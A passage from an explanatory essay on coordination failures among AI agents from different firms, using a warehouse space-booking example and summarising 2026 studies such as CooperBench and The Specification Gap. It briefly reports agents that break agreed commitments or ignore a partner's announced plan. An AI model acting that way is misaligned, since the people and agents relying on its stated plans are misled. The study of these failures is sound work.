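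Misalignment in this sense covers much more than conflicting assumptions. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined 242 records with that label and found 39 (16%) in which one agent clearly acted without taking account of what another knew, believed or intended. In one, an agent wrote a time such as "09:30" into a scheduling field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23. Many of the other 203 records involved faulty tools or message formats. The 39 may be an undercount, because Ishfaq and Melo were writing test questions and rejected any record that didn't clearly show what the agent should have done instead.

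Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation between agents on 652 programming tasks in *CooperBench*. In each task, two agents added different features to the same software, working on separate copies and sending each other messages. The features were compatible, but the agents had to change overlapping or related code. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features.

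The messages reduced clashes over which lines to edit but didn't significantly improve the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on line numbers but never discussed which values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | What it would look like in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| One agent announced its plan, and the other acted as if it hadn't | 42% | B's agent reports a late lorry, and A's agent takes the space anyway |
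| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | A's agent agrees to leave space 14 free and then fills it |
| The agents failed to exchange information | 26% | A's agent asks whether B still needs the space, and B's agent never replies |

Declaring assumptions may not be enough, because the agents in the largest group already had the information. Still, the researchers chose tasks in which agents were likely to conflict, and the models date from 2025. The agents also shared a goal, unlike agents of rival firms.

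Xia and colleagues found that an accurate message can help a great deal. They changed the behavior of 12 functions in Django, a widely used web framework, then had an agent write code that used the changed function without seeing the change. In 105 of 108 runs, the function and the new code each worked alone but failed together. When the agent received a short description of the finished change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the failure. The researchers generated that description from the change itself, so it was complete and correct, whereas agents in the middle of a job may have only a vague plan to share.

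The 97% failure rate doesn't show how common the problem is. Xia and colleagues also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, and only one of 834 runs failed because the changes were combined. Human developers had already reviewed those changes and probably made them compatible. Nobody yet has good figures for agents' work before review, which the warehouse would need.

### Assumptions that no agent declares

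All three detection methods start from assumptions that somebody has written down, but no agent can list everything it takes for granted. B's agent, for example, may never have considered whether bookings lapse. If asked to list its assumptions, it might mention the delivery date and the pallet size but leave out the only one that matters here, that bookings don't lapse.

One way to find conflicting assumptions is to ask agents specific questions. The booking form could require every agent to state when its booking ends if the goods don't arrive, and when other firms' bookings end. A and B would give different answers, and the service would detect the mismatch. This works well for conflicts that somebody anticipated, and a question can be added to the form after each new conflict, but the form can't find a kind of conflict that nobody has anticipated or seen before.

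Agents do not need to declare their assumptions if software compares their plans. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes that agents register what they intend to do, so that software can look for conflicting plans for the same resource at the same time. *Claim Plane* (2026) applies a similar check to coding agents before they write anything. Suppose B's agent has registered "use space 14 from 17 to 24 November", and at 17:00 A's agent registers "use space 14 from 18:05 today". The software reports an overlap, although neither agent has mentioned when bookings end.

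This is the best answer to the objection when agents compete for something countable. It is weaker for the price database, where the two agents write different functions. The software would detect an overlap only if both agents registered the whole price table as a resource, and then it would also report many harmless changes.

The firms can also test whether their agents use a word in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) gives two agents the same cases, records where they contradict each other in using a term, and limits important messages to the terms that pass. In the warehouse, a test case might be "It is 18:05 and the goods haven't arrived. Is the space booked?" The researchers tried the method on two small models they had trained to judge online content differently. Only two of six terms passed. Using only those two reduced disagreement from 5.3%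 to 2.6%, but the agents lost most of their vocabulary. The experiment was also very small, and the firms would have to retest their terms whenever one of them changed its model.

Running the agents together can reveal assumptions that nobody thought to test. Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the combination, and count only the tests that fail in combination and pass with each change alone:

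failures caused by combining = failures together − failures that also occur with any one change alone

The warehouse company could make this comparison during the test bookings it holds before a rule change. A's agent and B's agent would each handle the evening of 17 November correctly alone, but the test would fail when both took part. This failure would appear only if someone included a late lorry in the test. Some failures may also occur only when three agents take part, and ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

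A shared default can prevent harm from assumptions that nobody has found. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents built independently by different developers, and proposes giving them all the same general coordination principles, written in plain language. For the warehouse, one principle might be "If you aren't sure that another firm's booking has ended, treat it as still in force." But an agent that is sure won't apply this principle, and A's agent may be quite sure about 18:00.

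These replies make the objection much weaker but don't fully answer it. The firms can find many conflicts without knowing the assumptions behind them, although some will still appear only when two lorries arrive.

### Settling the conflict

Once they have found a conflict, the agents and their owners can respond in several ways. Each depends on different information in the log.

| Response | What the log must contain | Main weakness |
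|---|---|---|
| Ask the other agent | The question, the answer and the deadline for replying | The answer may be missing or wrong |
| Use an authoritative source | Which source, its version and the value it gave | It may not cover the question |
| Pause dependent actions | Which actions depend on which assumption | Waiting costs money |
| Undo | Which actions took effect and how to reverse them | Some actions are irreversible |
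| Refer to the owners | Both assumptions, what depends on each and the time left | People may be slow or asleep |

Asking another agent a question takes little effort, but it is unreliable without a deadline. One CooperBench agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so both carried on with possibly incompatible assumptions. In that study's successful negotiations, agents offered complete alternatives, such as "either you take space 14 and I take space 22, or the other way round", so the other agent only had to choose one.

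Two agents can also agree on something false. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that a planning agent and an acting agent worked together better when they compared their understanding of the situation and reconciled differences. According to the paper, consistency alone doesn't ensure correctness. If A's and B's agents both settle on 18:00 but the booking service keeps bookings until midnight, their shared assumption conflicts with how the service works.

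Consulting an authoritative source works better than negotiating if the source has the answer. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents each write half of the same program. One was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which are incompatible. Beyond that, each received only the names and inputs of the functions. A third agent then tried to combine the halves. When it had the full specification, its results passed 88.9% of the tests, about the same as when a single agent wrote everything. A report of where the two halves conflicted made no difference on its own, and adding it to the full specification lowered the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points.

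The warehouse's alert should therefore report both the disagreement and the rule that settles it. If it reads only "A and B disagree about space 14", neither agent can proceed, but adding "bookings last until cancelled" lets A's agent know to look elsewhere. Supplying the specification early is also better. When Chacón Sartori gave it to the two writers at the start, their combined code passed 58.2% of the tests, up from 24.6% without it. The writers' instructions to prefer different formats probably explain part of the remaining gap.

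If no source has the answer, the service should pause whatever depends on the disputed assumption and let everything else continue. Language models seem to be very bad at working out what to pause. *NAQD Env* (2026) gave three models, each with three different prompts, 350 scenarios in which they had to withdraw only the work affected by a failure. At best, they withdrew 6% of the work they should have, and only one of 3,150 runs was completely right. Software should do this instead, using recorded dependencies like de Kleer's labels. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) does something similar for conversations. It follows the recorded links behind a statement and rejects the statement if anything it depends on no longer holds.

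Undoing is needed when the service finds the conflict too late to pause. If A's pallet is already in space 14, the company can move it, but only if the log shows where it came from and what else depended on it being there. A's agent may also have told a customer to collect the paint from that space, and moving the pallet doesn't correct that message.

In the example, the rules don't define when a booking ends, so the owners have to decide. At 17:30, the service could hold A's lorry in the yard and send both logistics managers the two assumptions and a list of what depends on each. B's lorry is already on the road, so A would lose less by waiting than B would by turning back. The managers might agree by 17:45 that B keeps space 14 tonight and A takes space 22.

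That settles only one evening, so the firms still need a general definition of a current booking. They could publish a new version of the rule set in which a booking without goods lapses at 20:00 on its first day unless the firm confirms that the lorry is on its way. The booking service should then store an end time with every booking and stop accepting an agent's statement about whether a booking is current.
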